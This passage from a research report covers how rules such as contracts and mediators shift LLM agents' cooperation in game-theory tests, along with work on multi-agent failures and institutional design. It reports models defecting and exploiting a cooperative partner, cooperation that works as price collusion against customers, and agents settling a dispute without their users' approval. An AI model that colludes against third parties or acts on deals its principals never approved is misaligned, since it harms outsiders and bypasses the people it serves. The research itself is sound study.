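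In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
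| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

With no extra rule, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others took advantage of it. In all four games, contracts recovered most of what the models had been losing. Repetition worked well in two games but poorly in the other two.

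The researchers had proved that all these rules can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although reputation may need the fuller record and a longer history than the models had. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome to expect. The differences in the table come from how well the models used the rules.

### Why some rules worked better

Reputation failed partly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They punished reliably, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round. In the traveller's dilemma and public goods games, most models also defected often in the first round, before seeing anyone else defect. A longer record made the results worse, as longer histories had for one model in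 *The Memory Curse*.

A contract is easier to use than a mediator because once the players have signed a good one, cooperating has the highest payoff. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators worked less well in mixed groups because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate, even when delegating was the best choice.

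Self-interest was one of the most common justifications in the models' written reasoning under every rule, and concern for fairness almost never appeared, so the models had not become kinder. If the rules work through self-interest, they should survive competition between models. The researchers tested this by simulating users who gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without any rule, the average payoff fell from 7 to 2. It rose to 99 with repetition and to 100 with mediators and contracts. The same kind of pressure had spread selfish agents through large groups in the imitation runs of Willis and colleagues, where no rule made cooperation advantageous.

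The averages don't show losses for individual models. In public goods with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These figures varied widely between runs, but they fit the researchers' observation that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts. A contract can therefore raise the group's total and still leave one user worse off than with no contract.

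Reputation did much better in an extra game that required coordination more than restraint. In a stag hunt where the payoff for hunting together was 5, the models averaged 3.7 without a rule, 4.3 with contracts and about 4.9 with either form of reputation. Contracts had been the best of the four rules when the agents' incentives conflicted, but they were the worst in this game, where GPT-4o and the Qwen model struggled with them.

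The games in *CoopEval* are tiny, and the experiment enforced every contract automatically and at no cost. It also left out anyone who might suffer from the agents' cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, cooperation means that two sellers keep their prices high, which their customers would see as collusion. The experiment also excluded non-binding talk. In theory, such talk makes no difference in these games, but in Ostrom's experiment talk alone more than tripled people's gains.

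### Failures among agents that share a goal

In December 2026, Andrew Hall and colleagues at Anthropic applied ideas from political economy, the study of how societies make collective decisions, to teams of AI agents. They examined five failures: the tragedy of the commons, rule proliferation, coordination failures, information cascades and free riding. Anthropic had seen four of the five in its own multi-agent systems, which range from a few agents to thousands. The researchers reproduced failures under controlled conditions and tested whether different rules, processes or incentives helped agents cooperate.

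Rule proliferation is the build-up of rules until they get in the way of the work they were meant to help. An information cascade occurs when members of a group copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Suppose agents choose one after another between two options, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. One time in nine, the first two agents both have wrong evidence and choose the wrong option. The third agent sees their choices, which outweigh its own evidence, so it should copy them even if that evidence is right. Every later agent is in the same position, so the whole group chooses the wrong option although every agent wants the right one.

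Hall and colleagues start from the idea that a group can fail even if its members want the same thing and each behaves reasonably. Their agents largely work towards a common goal, so the experiments test institutions more than goal mismatch. The tragedy of the commons and free riding are closest to this report's subject, because both become social dilemmas when agents have different principals. A remedy that works for a team with a shared goal might fail when the principals differ. For instance, if agents overuse a resource only because none of them can see the total demand, showing them the total may be enough. Agents that gain from overuse would also need a limit or a charge.

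The researchers are optimistic that institutions can fix some of these problems, "at least in the short run", and describe their experiments as an early hint of which human solutions also work for agents. Some simple rules have already helped agents with different users. One, which Paliskara and colleagues tried, barred agents from placing a group order while they had unread messages.

### Better institutions or better models?

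Several recent papers argue that improving each model's behaviour, the aim of most AI safety work, can't prevent failures that arise between models. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues argue that agents sharing limited resources, such as computing power, databases and open-source code, can produce unsafe outcomes as a group even if each agent is well aligned. They therefore argue that researchers should study such groups as governed systems.

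*Institutional AI* (2026) adds that training may have a limited effect on how agents behave in real use. It proposes optimising roles, incentives, monitoring and accountability as well. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes institutions more as the conditions that let a group become capable at all than as restraints on agents.

The opposite view is that conflicts will fade as models get better at understanding one another. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one backend. Under the same rules, Mythos 5's agents almost always reached a truce, while agents from two older models usually did not.

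*CoopEval* varied both the rules and the models, so it offers evidence for each side. In groups of mixed models, rules made the larger difference, raising the average payoff from 7 to 80. Without a rule, newer models defected more consistently than the older GPT-4o. But agents also have to be able to use a rule. With mediators, GPT-4o's own payoff averaged 24 on the same scale, compared with about 86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini.

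The two experiments are compatible. The agents in the backend dispute could leave each other messages and see whether a rival had stopped its attacks, and a more capable agent could use both to reach and keep a truce. In a single prisoner's dilemma with no rule, there is no such deal to reach, and a more capable agent is only more likely to notice that defecting leaves it better off. Better models are therefore likely to help most where agents can negotiate and check what the others do, and much less where nothing makes a promise binding.

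The two remedies may also become hard to separate. The models in CoopEval wrote the contracts and mediators' plans themselves, and Huang and colleagues accept that capable AI systems may eventually design and run institutions. They argue that people should still have a say in the values those institutions follow, because people bear the consequences. The truce tournaments show why this matters, since the agents invented a fair-looking way to settle the dispute that none of their users had approved.

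Contracts between agents need someone to enforce them, which is harder when the agents belong to different companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A platform could then offer CoopEval's contracts to its own customers, but an agent from another platform could break a deal without penalty. Baronchelli would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as in markets, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.
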